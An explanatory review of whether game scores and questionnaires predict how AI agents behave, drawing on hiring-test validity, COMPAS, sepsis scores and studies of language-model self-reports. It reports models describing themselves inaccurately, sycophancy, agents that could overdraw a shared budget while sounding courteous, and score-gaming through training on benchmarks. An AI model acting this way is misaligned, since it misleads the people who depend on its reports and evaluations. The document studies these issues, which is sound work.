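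The Guidelines also do not accept a test's reputation, sales literature or popularity in place of evidence. Similarly, a benchmark described as a measure of cooperation and cited in many model announcements would still need a study linking its scores to how deployed agents behave.

On October 16, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House's regulatory office a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version of the Guidelines, likely including the guidance on validation, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). That version stays in force until the rule takes effect. The withdrawal would not by itself end employers' liability under the Civil Rights Act for tests with unequal effects, nor would it affect whether the technical advice is sound.

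### Carrying validity to another job

Psychologists once expected a test's validity to vary between workplaces, because studies of the same test kept giving different results. Schmidt and Hunter were among those who argued that much of this variation was due to chance. The older studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) averaged about 75 people. If the true correlation between test scores and job performance were 0.25 in every workplace, studies of that size would still produce correlations ranging from about 0.02 to 0.45. Validity generalization pools many such studies to estimate a test's validity in workplaces where nobody has studied it.

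Pooling removes chance differences, but real ones may remain. The estimates of Sackett and colleagues include how much validity varies between settings:

| Selection procedure | 1998 estimate | Revised average | Value that about 90% of settings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
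| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed scheme, have the highest average validity. But an employer that wants some assurance of a useful result in an unfamiliar setting might prefer a job knowledge test, whose validity varies less.

The Guidelines let an employer rely on a study done elsewhere if job analyses show that workers in both places perform substantially the same major work behaviors. SIOP accepts such studies too, along with evidence pooled from many studies. Researchers have no comparable pool for AI agents. If a game score predicted how purchasing agents treated one regular supplier, a firm whose agents deal with strangers could not assume the same result, because cooperation in games often changes when the partners do. One more study might not settle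 the matter, since with 20 independent models and a true correlation of 0.25, the observed correlation could fall anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6 by chance.

### Applying these standards to tests of AI

Several recent papers apply parts of this tradition to AI. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI systems for recruiting people, treats validity as an argument that connects a job, a test, a criterion and a decision. On this view, calling a cooperation score valid requires saying what decision it will be used to make. The review also notes that SIOP wants AI-based hiring tests to meet the same standards as traditional ones. Those tests assess people, however, while a firm choosing an agent has to assess the AI itself.

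*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) comes close to a job analysis for models. It rates workplace tasks by the abilities they require and compares these with a model's results on 19,576 test items from existing benchmarks. The profiles cover what a model can do, but a similar scheme for cooperation could rate tasks by how much an agent could gain at a partner's expense and how likely the partner would be to find out.

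Research on validity has mostly compared tests with other tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks to see whether those that claim to measure the same thing agree (convergent validity) and those that claim to measure different things diverge (discriminant validity). A cooperation benchmark that ranked models exactly as a mathematics test does would fail the second check, and researchers could discover this before deploying any agent. Passing both checks would not show that the benchmark predicts conduct, which Caban lists as a separate requirement. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that research explicitly assessing the validity of AI benchmarks is still limited, and calls on test developers to publish results for each item so that others can do more such research.

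*Measure what Matters* (2025) gives models situational judgment tests, a type of hiring test that describes a difficult moment at work and asks what the person should or would do. One of its checks compares the models' answers with their self-reports on a personality questionnaire. Sackett and colleagues estimated the validity of situational judgment tests for human applicants at 0.26, which was possible because employers had recorded how those people performed at work.

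## Risk scores in courts and hospitals

An employer can rate the work of everyone it hires, but AI agents may interact thousands of times for each harmful conflict. Scores that courts and hospitals use to predict rare or harmful events are therefore a closer precedent than hiring tests. Outside researchers have closely examined two of these scores: COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection.

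### COMPAS and its errors

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that converts the answers to 137 questions about a defendant into a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. It counted scores of 5 and above as a prediction of reoffending.

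| | Score 1–4 | Score 5–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again | 2,681 | 1,282 |
| Arrested again | 1,216 | 2,035 |

COMPAS correctly predicted whether 65.4% of these defendants would reoffend. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for 54.9%. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified an important mistake in ProPublica's two-year data, so the exact reoffending rates may be somewhat off. The data also count arrests rather than crimes, and arrests depend partly on whom the police watch. Records of conflicts between agents would be skewed in the same way if some firms monitored their agents more closely than others did.

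ProPublica's main charge was that COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and white defendants. Here "flagged" means a score of 5 or more:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

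Northpointe, which made COMPAS, disputed the analysis. Defenders of the score pointed to the last row, where a flag means nearly the same risk for both groups. ProPublica stressed the two rows above it, where Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend.

Both descriptions are accurate, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) examines the arithmetic that connects them. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The share of non-reoffenders with a flag must then be

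*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* had been the same for white defendants as for Black defendants, the score would have flagged 27% of white non-reoffenders, still far below 45%. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't equalize all of these figures. The same would hold for agents if those that hold deposits get into more conflicts than those that pay on delivery. A cooperation score's flags could be equally reliable for both kinds, yet the score could still wrongly flag a larger share of the harmless deposit-holders. Researchers should decide beforehand which error matters more to the people who will use the score.

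### Two variables against 137

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, asked whether COMPAS needed so much information. They fitted a simple statistical model to seven facts about each Broward County defendant. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the model was right 66.6% of the time. A model using only age and number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS. The simple models had the advantage of being built on Broward County defendants.

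Dressel and Farid also recruited 400 people online to read short descriptions of defendants and guess who would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, got nearly identical results under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets. The finding about human guesses therefore doesn't seem to generalize well.

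The two-variable model is the more useful precedent for agents. A large set of cooperation games should have to predict an agent's behavior better than a few facts a buyer could quickly look up, such as which developer made the model and whether the developer's earlier agents drew complaints. Cooperation rates in Affonso's games varied by developer, so the developer's name alone might predict behavior about as well as the games do.

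### Ranking risks and stating them correctly

Accuracy depends on the cutoff, so researchers usually report discrimination, which is how well a score separates cases with the event from cases without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For COMPAS, ProPublica calculated a closely related measure that also accounts for when people reoffended, and got 0.64. Northpointe had reported 0.68 and cited a rule of thumb that 0.70 or above is satisfactory.

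Calibration means that predicted risks match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives many agents a 10% risk of overdrawing a shared budget, about 10% of them should overdraw it.

A score can be calibrated without ranking agents by risk, or the reverse. Suppose half of all purchasing agents overdraw in 2% of months and the other half in 10%. A forecast of 6% for every agent is calibrated on average, but its AUC is 0.5 and it can't help anyone choose between agents. A forecast of 20% for the lower-risk half and 90% for the higher-risk half ranks the two correctly, but both figures are far too high.

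A cooperation rate of 80% has no calibration until someone relates it to recorded conduct, because it isn't a forecast of any event. A score that only ranks models is enough for a firm choosing between two of them, but a firm deciding how much money an agent may spend without approval, or an insurer setting a premium, needs to know the actual risk.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and his colleagues published an external validation, a test on patients outside the data used to build the model. They found an AUC of 0.63 across nearly 40,000 hospital stays, according to the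 University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Singh traced the gap mainly to the definition of the outcome. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. He said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it tested whether the model could predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it.

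Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients. That is a reasonable objection to the count of false alarms, but it doesn't explain the AUC of 0.63, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing mattered. They evaluated the same model on 77,582 hospital stays, and changed only which predictions counted:

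| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that clinicians had begun treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model appears to have relied heavily on orders from clinicians who already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the outcome gets into the prediction. A score for agents that used complaints from partners or newly revoked permissions could look just as impressive, but the firm would learn only what its staff already knew. Games played before deployment mostly avoid this problem.

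The second version of Epic's sepsis model did better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But to catch 60% of cases, one site needed a cutoff of 14 and another needed 37, although each had tuned the model to its own patients. A hospital that used another's cutoff could have missed many cases or raised far too many alarms. For the same reason, a firm should be wary of adopting another firm's minimum cooperation score.

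### When the event is rare

At the site with the highest AUC (0.92) in Wong and colleagues' study, only 20% of alerts were correct, compared with 26% at a site with an AUC of 0.85. Sepsis was rarer at the first site (1.8% of encounters, compared with 6.4%), so a larger share of its patients could set off false alarms.

COMPAS has the same problem. Its score for violent reoffending ranks people about as well as its general score. But only 20% of the people flagged by the violence score were later arrested for a violent crime, while 61% of those flagged by the general score were later arrested for some crime. The main difference is that 11% of defendants in the violence data were rearrested for a violent crime, whereas 45% in the general data were rearrested for any crime.

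Harmful conflict involving AI agents could be far rarer than the events that risk scores predict in courts and hospitals. Suppose it occurs in one of every 1,000 interactions, and a test flags 90% of harmful interactions (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). In 100,000 interactions, the test would correctly flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 1.8% of its 5,085 flags would be correct. For half to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

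Such a test could still be useful. An alarm raises the estimated risk from 0.1% to 1.8%. That increase might justify holding a payment for an hour while somebody checks it, but it would be poor grounds for banning a supplier's agent.

### What it costs to compare two rare rates

Suppose researchers want to know whether agents built on a low-scoring model cause harmful conflicts twice as often as agents built on a high-scoring one, at rates of 2 and 1 per 10,000 dealings. The standard approximation for the number of dealings needed from each model is

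*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With these rates, *n* is about 235,000 dealings per model. A firm whose agent completes 1,000 a day would need almost eight months to reach that number. It would expect only about 24 conflicts from the better model and 47 from the worse one.

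The formula assumes that dealings are independent, but an agent that has a dispute with a supplier may well have another with the same supplier the next day. If dealings come in groups of 100 with the same partner, a correlation of only 0.01 within groups roughly doubles the number of dealings required, to about 470,000.

More common outcomes require far less data to study. Telling a rate of 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 independent dealings per model, a hundredth as many as telling 0.01% from 0.02%. Researchers could therefore count overdraft attempts that a spending limit blocked, provided they can show that these attempts are associated with the serious conflicts they care about. But however many dealings they collect, a study of two models has only two cases for testing whether game scores predict behavior.

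### Scores that change what they predict

If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. The opposite error is also possible. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, so an alert that prompted those orders could help produce a recorded case and then be counted as correct. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, with no alerts to clinicians, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

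Predictions that affect their own outcomes are called performative. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any influential economic forecast would invalidate itself. Later scholars showed that a forecast can match the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose a purchasing agent would overdraw in 8% of months if nobody issued a forecast, and the firm adds checks that lower this rate by 0.6 percentage points for each point of forecast risk. A forecast of 8% produces a rate of 3.2% and looks wrong, while a forecast of 5% produces a rate of 5%.

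The firm is better off with the wrong forecast because it overdraws less often. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) argues more generally that researchers can always find calibrated predictions of this kind efficiently, but these predictions are not always desirable.

Once buyers pick agents by cooperation score, the score could affect how the agents behave. Firms may give high scorers bigger budgets and less supervision, which gives them more chances to do harm, while close supervision keeps low scorers out of trouble. The score could then look useless, or even reversed, although it had ranked the models correctly. The score could also be self-fulfilling. A supplier whose agent expects cooperation may cooperate first, and in Affonso's games Claude Opus 4.6 usually answered cooperation with cooperation. Developers would also have a reason to train models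 on the games, which could raise scores without changing conduct anywhere else. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) discusses the connection between performative prediction and Goodhart's law, but treats performative prediction as more than a new name for the law.

Buyers should therefore choose agents without using the game scores, as in a predictive hiring study, and supervisors shouldn't see the scores. If the scores are already public, researchers need to record the budget, permissions and supervision each agent received, and compare agents that worked under similar conditions.

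### What TRIPOD+AI asks for

Medical researchers have a common standard for reporting studies like these. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model. It doesn't require external validation, or temporal validation, which tests a model on later cases than those used to build it. Collins and colleagues say explicitly that the checklist doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model. It requires researchers to report enough for readers to see which kind of test they ran. Several items carry over directly to cooperation scores:

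| What researchers should report | For a cooperation score |
|---|---|
| Dates of data collection and follow-up | When the models played the games and when the dealings took place |
| Differences between development and evaluation data | Changes in firms, jobs, scaffolds, partners and model versions |
| Treatments received | Spending limits, payment holds and human approval |
| Outcome, time horizon and any blinding | Overdrafts within six months, and whether the people judging them knew the scores |
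| Reasons for the sample size | Number of independent models and of dealings per model |
| Protocol and registration, or a statement that there was none | Where readers can find the analysis plan, and whether it predates the outcomes |

A study could complete every row of the checklist and still be weak, for example if it tested a score on the same agents used to build it and reported this openly. Collins and colleagues direct readers to a separate tool, PROBAST, for judging quality. They designed the checklist mainly for non-generative models, although they think many of its principles apply to generative ones.

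Temporal validation is harder to interpret for AI agents than for patients, because developers often release a new model version within a few months. If a score from January fails to predict behavior in June, the score may have been poor or the developer may have changed the model. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping some agents on the January version and by recording forecasts before the later interactions begin, as OpenAI has done with forecasts of its own models' misbehavior.

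## Questionnaires given to language models and what the models then did

Researchers who study language models have few records like those psychologists used to check hiring tests or hospitals used to check sepsis scores, but several have compared models' answers to questionnaires with what the models then did. Most early work used personality inventories written for people. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* (2023) reported that models' answers differ systematically from typical human ones, so their scores don't mean the same thing as a person's. The scores could still predict behavior, and later studies tested whether they do.

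### Sexism, racism and moral values

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three established questionnaires. They paired each questionnaire with a task that somebody might really give a model:

| | Questionnaire | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, 22 items | Gender-stereotyped wording in 48 reference letters, half for women and half for men |
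| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, 8 items | Whether white users got recommendations for better-off neighborhoods than Black users did |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 30 items | Advice on 227 dilemmas about authority, purity, fairness, loyalty and care |

The questionnaires did reasonably well on some of the usual checks. Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as a sample of 144 people did. Scores on different questionnaires also correlated much as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

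Reversing the order of the answer options affected answers more than changing the punctuation did. Google's Gemma 3 1B changed every answer on the racism scale when the options were reversed, but none when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon. Testing only the punctuation change would have made the model's answers look perfectly reliable.

The questionnaires did not predict behavior. Every correlation between a score and its task was negative or weakly positive, and those for sexism and racism were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism questionnaire but wrote the most stereotyped reference letters, narrowly ahead of Mistral 7B. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

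Model size may explain part of the negative result for racism. Larger models within a family tended to have lower racism scores but wider gaps between the neighborhoods they recommended to white and Black users. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the gap on the researchers' index grew from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest. Larger models may be better both at picking the approved answer and at connecting a user's race with a neighborhood.

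The letter task also has a flaw that would make any test look less valid. The researchers counted words from several lists, and the list of "communal" words, which they treat as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". The phrase "her work" therefore adds a communal word to a letter, but "his work" doesn't. This means part of the sexism score comes from English grammar, a problem called criterion contamination. It can't explain the results for racism or morality, but it makes the sexism result less convincing.

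### Three hundred questions written for models

Questionnaires written for people may fail because they ask about the wrong traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers was given every item 30 times. For 240 items, the model rated a statement about itself, and for the other 60 it chose among four responses to a described situation.

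The ratings formed five traits, and each model's scores were almost identical from one half of the runs to the other (correlations of at least 0.965). To see what the models actually did, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to 20 everyday prompts. Three AI judges rated all of them, though no judge rated a model from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the same responses. The correlations across the 25 models were:

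| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses, urges caution) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, offers to continue) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

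The average correlation between the models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings explains only a small part of this weak correlation. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings (0.62), and people and AI judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match those judgments. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average.

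Verbosity may be the one exception. Self-reported verbosity had a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings, which rises to 0.71 after correcting for unreliability in both measures. But the interval around the 0.40 includes zero, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

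Getting 50 models to answer a questionnaire is much easier than collecting comparable records of what they do. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a personality inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

### How an AI judge can make a bad test look good

For responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who had only the AI judges' ratings would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The judges would also have seemed trustworthy, because their ratings correlated 0.59 with people's. This should worry anyone who plans to have an AI model judge whether an agent cooperated.

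These figures can occur together if the judges and the questionnaire share something that has little to do with the behavior. Suppose responses vary in two unrelated ways, how well they actually serve the user and how closely they follow a typical helpful-assistant style. All scores below have a standard deviation of 1:

- A human rating is 0.8 × service plus noise.
- An AI judge's rating is 0.6 × service + 0.6 × style plus noise.
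- A self-report is 0.8 × style plus noise.

The self-report contains no information about service, so its correlation with human ratings is zero. But it correlates with the judge's rating at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, as do the human ratings. Averaging over many such judges would remove their individual noise and raise both correlations to 0.57, so the uninformative self-report would appear to predict service better.

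Contreras's data are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. If a single quality lay behind all three measures, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, about 0.32. The observed correlation of 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. The difference between the correlations of 0.53 and 0.18 is only just significant (*p* = 0.042), before correcting for the five traits examined. Before Contreras corrected a scoring error, the analysis had seemed to rule out a single common quality.

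Some of the difference also comes from noise in the human ratings, but correcting for this raises 0.18 only to 0.26. Obvious features of the text don't explain the judges' agreement with the self-reports either, since the correlation between the two rose to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

On verbosity, he could see that the judges were responding to length, because their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges therefore tracked length better than people did, but a researcher who wants to measure length can count the words.

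A similar mistake could easily happen with cooperation. A model trained to write warmly might pick "cooperate" in a described game and also send courteous messages to a supplier's agent. An AI judge reading those messages might call the model cooperative even if it was overdrawing the budget it shares with the supplier's agent. The game score would then seem to predict cooperation when it had predicted only politeness. This problem could affect the study that related 41 models' play to their work in scientific teams, because it relied on AI-judged outcomes.

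Using judges from other developers doesn't fully solve the problem, because Contreras did that and still found the gap, and models from different companies can share errors. Payment records would be a better criterion than anyone's opinion of the messages. Where the outcome requires judgment, such as whether an agent misled its partner, researchers should have people rate a sample and compare the game scores with those ratings directly. Evidence that the AI judge usually agrees with people isn't enough, as the service and style example shows.

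The human sample also has to be fairly large. Contreras had a median of 37 human ratings per model, but the reliability of those ratings was only 0.31 to 0.62, depending on the trait.

### When self-reports did predict behavior

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, looked for conditions under which a model's answers would match its behavior. They tested 11 models on four tasks and varied three things:

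- *The questionnaire.* One version used the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits. The other followed the Theory of Planned Behavior, which asks about attitudes and intentions toward one specific action, such as flipping cards carefully in the card game that comes next.
- *The session.* The model did the task either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a new one.
- *The source of variation.* The researchers either changed technical settings and the system prompt, or gave the model one of 30 character descriptions (personas).

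Prediction returned when the questions were about the specific behavior and the task followed in the same conversation. Leaving out implicit bias, the average correlation was 0.40, within the range usually found in people. The Big Five predicted essentially nothing in either kind of session. Starting a new conversation had very different effects on the four tasks:

| Task | Same conversation | New conversation | Match between behavior in the two |
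|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy (going along with others) | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The last column shows why the collapse occurred for sycophancy. How much a model went along with others after answering the questionnaire was unrelated to how much it did so without the questionnaire. The models' answers stayed fairly stable, but having the questions in the conversation changed their behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues call this priming, since a model asked to evaluate a way of acting tends to adopt it. A firm could use this by having its agent state a policy before each negotiation, but that would steer the agent rather than predict what it would otherwise do.

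The relation between models' questionnaire answers and their behavior was most stable for implicit bias, but it was negative. Models gave more stereotyped answers in the runs where they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Researchers can still use a reliably negative correlation for prediction if they know its direction beforehand.

Personas didn't restore the correlations between self-reports and behavior that were lost in new conversations. They generally made self-reports more consistent between sessions, but the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38, and the correlation for sycophancy reached only 0.09. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in new conversations, with or without personas. An agent that describes itself as a fair-minded negotiator may just be repeating its instructions.

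Even the 0.40 correlation is less encouraging than it looks for a firm choosing between models, because each correlation compares about 54 runs of one model under different settings. It shows whether that model's behavior shifts along with its answers, not whether models with better answers behave better. Contreras made the comparison between models that such a firm needs, and found almost no relation between answers and behavior.

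### Whether games avoid the problem

In a cooperation game, researchers record a model's choices rather than its description of itself. Those choices affect the payoffs, and in a repeated game the other player can respond to them. Nobody has to judge whether a move was cooperative. Both Contreras and Jung's group recommend observing what models do over asking them about it, and games go some way toward that.

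A model playing a cooperation game still reads a description and returns a word, and no money changes hands. The same things that distort its answers to a questionnaire can distort its choice in the game. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) lists several, including the framing of the prompt and the aims of the model's training. It's also usually obvious which move in a Prisoner's Dilemma looks nicer, which puts pressure on the model to choose it. That pressure can't be overwhelming, though, since the recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested all defected in one-shot dilemmas.

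Contreras's 60 described situations resemble one-shot games because the model had to choose what it would do. If these choices and the models' self-descriptions reflected the same tendency, they should have ranked the models similarly, but their average correlation was −0.07. Asking for a choice therefore changes the result. The study doesn't show whether the choices predict behavior better, because he didn't compare them with the models' actual responses, but he cites earlier research in which such items narrowed the gap between self-report and behavior without closing it.

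Kocielnik and colleagues' results are more worrying for games, because their tasks also recorded choices, as games do. Behavior in the card game correlated at only 0.41 between conversations with and without the questionnaire, and sycophancy did not correlate at all. Game scores could be just as sensitive to what comes before the game, and the large effect of Han and colleagues' one-line instructions suggests that some are.

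A deployed purchasing agent, like a model playing a game, reads and writes text, and software then carries out the payments it writes. A game is therefore not a poor test merely because it is only text. Its value as a test depends on how closely it resembles the agent's work. A payoff table states what each choice is worth and offers two labeled moves, but an agent in the middle of a long exchange with a supplier may have to notice for itself that it could take more than its share.

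Researchers can test whether this difference matters before they have field data. They could give each model the same dilemma twice, once as a payoff table and once as a purchasing job with a working budget tool and another agent drawing on the same account. If the models rank differently in the two versions, the payoff table is probably a poor guide to behavior on the job.

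## The study of 41 models in six games and in science teams

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens compared how models play games with how well agents built on the same models work together on a longer job. They published *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* in April 2026 and expanded it from 35 models to 41 in an October revision. It is probably the most direct test so far of whether game play predicts teamwork. All the models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Kumar and colleagues conclude that game scores predict the quality of a team's work even after accounting for general ability, and that cooperative disposition is therefore a distinct property of a model.

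### Six games for ten players

By default, ten players in two groups of five played each game. A model's score is based on its average choice, such as the effort it gave or the tokens it took.

| Game | Each player's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 10 | Twice the lowest effort among all ten players, minus the player's own effort |
| Common pool | Tokens to take from a pool of 100, up to 10 | Tokens taken, plus a tenth of three times what remains |
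| Common pool with sanctions | The same, then whether to pay to punish others | As above, but each token spent on punishment costs its target 2 |
| Collective risk | Tokens to contribute in each of ten rounds, up to 10 | Tokens saved, with a 50% chance that everyone loses them if the total contributed is under 100 |
| O-Ring | Units to withdraw from a shared pool for the team's work, up to 10 | 20 minus the player's withdrawal if both teams produce enough, otherwise minus the withdrawal |
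| Public goods | How to split 10 tokens between keeping them, a team pool and a global pool | Tokens kept, plus equal shares of the team pool (doubled) and the global pool (increased by half) |

These games test different things. In the common pool, taking one more token gains a player 0.7 and costs the group 2, so a selfish player takes everything allowed. In the weakest-link game, nobody gains by choosing a lower number than the others. If all ten players choose 10, each earns 10, but if one chooses 0, everybody who chose 10 loses 10, so a player might choose a low number out of caution rather than selfishness.

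Some models seemed to answer with high numbers regardless of the game. In the April data, small models such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the common pool and put in 9.9 to 10 units of effort in the weakest-link game. In the collective-risk game they contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round, when 1 from each player would have been enough. (The paper gives the fair share as 1.25, which would be right for eight players.) Always answering with a high number looks perfectly cooperative in the weakest-link game and as greedy as possible in the common pool. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B took about 4 to 5 tokens from the pool and contributed 1 to 2 per round to the collective-risk target.

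Kumar and colleagues checked whether a second wording of the prompts changed how the models played. On average, it made almost no difference to how close models came to the best group outcome, so they used one wording from then on. However, the models' ranking could still differ between wordings even if the average barely changed.

### Four teams and one budget

For the science tasks, copies of one model filled every role in four teams of two or three agents. A data team described and cleaned a synthetic dataset, a modeling team built a predictive model, an evaluation team tested it, and a writing team turned the other teams' files into a report. One of the four tasks was in ecology, where a good report had to give the right number of species and identify an abrupt change in the ecosystem.

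All four teams drew on one budget of between $0.50 and $10, which paid for every token they read or wrote. The agents were warned to be brief when 30% was left and told to finish at once when 15% was left. Depending on the condition, they could see the whole budget, only their own team's spending, or neither. Some were also prompted to think about what other agents knew and wanted. Kumar and colleagues ran a sample of the possible combinations, usually five times each. The revised study has 15,682 runs across 3,473 combinations of model and condition.

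OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then judged each report, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

- *Completeness* is how many of seven standard sections, from abstract to conclusion, have real content.
- *Quality* covers sound methods, specific numbers, statistical tests and use of the other teams' results.
- *Accuracy* is whether the report found the patterns that the researchers had built into the data.

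The budget was probably too generous to test sharing, though it otherwise looks like a good stand-in for the shared account of two purchasing agents. If money rarely ran out, an agent that spent freely took little from the others. The teams paid $0.0005 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.003 per 1,000 output tokens. At those prices, and with the average token counts in the revised paper, 39 of the 41 models would have spent less than the smallest budget, $0.50, on a typical run. At the median token counts, a run would have cost about 15 cents. Individual runs could have cost much more than the average, but budget size had no detectable effect on any of the three outcomes in the April analysis.

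### Linking the games to the reports

The statistical analysis has two levels. The first allows for noise in the game scores. Each model's average comes from 50 to 200 simulations, so Kumar and colleagues treat it as a noisy reading of a true score *θ*, and pull imprecise averages toward the mean for all models. The second level predicts the score of model *i*'s report in condition *k*:

*y*ᵢₖ = *α* + *β*·*θ*ᵢ + *γ*·*x*ₖ + *δ*·*b*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢₖ

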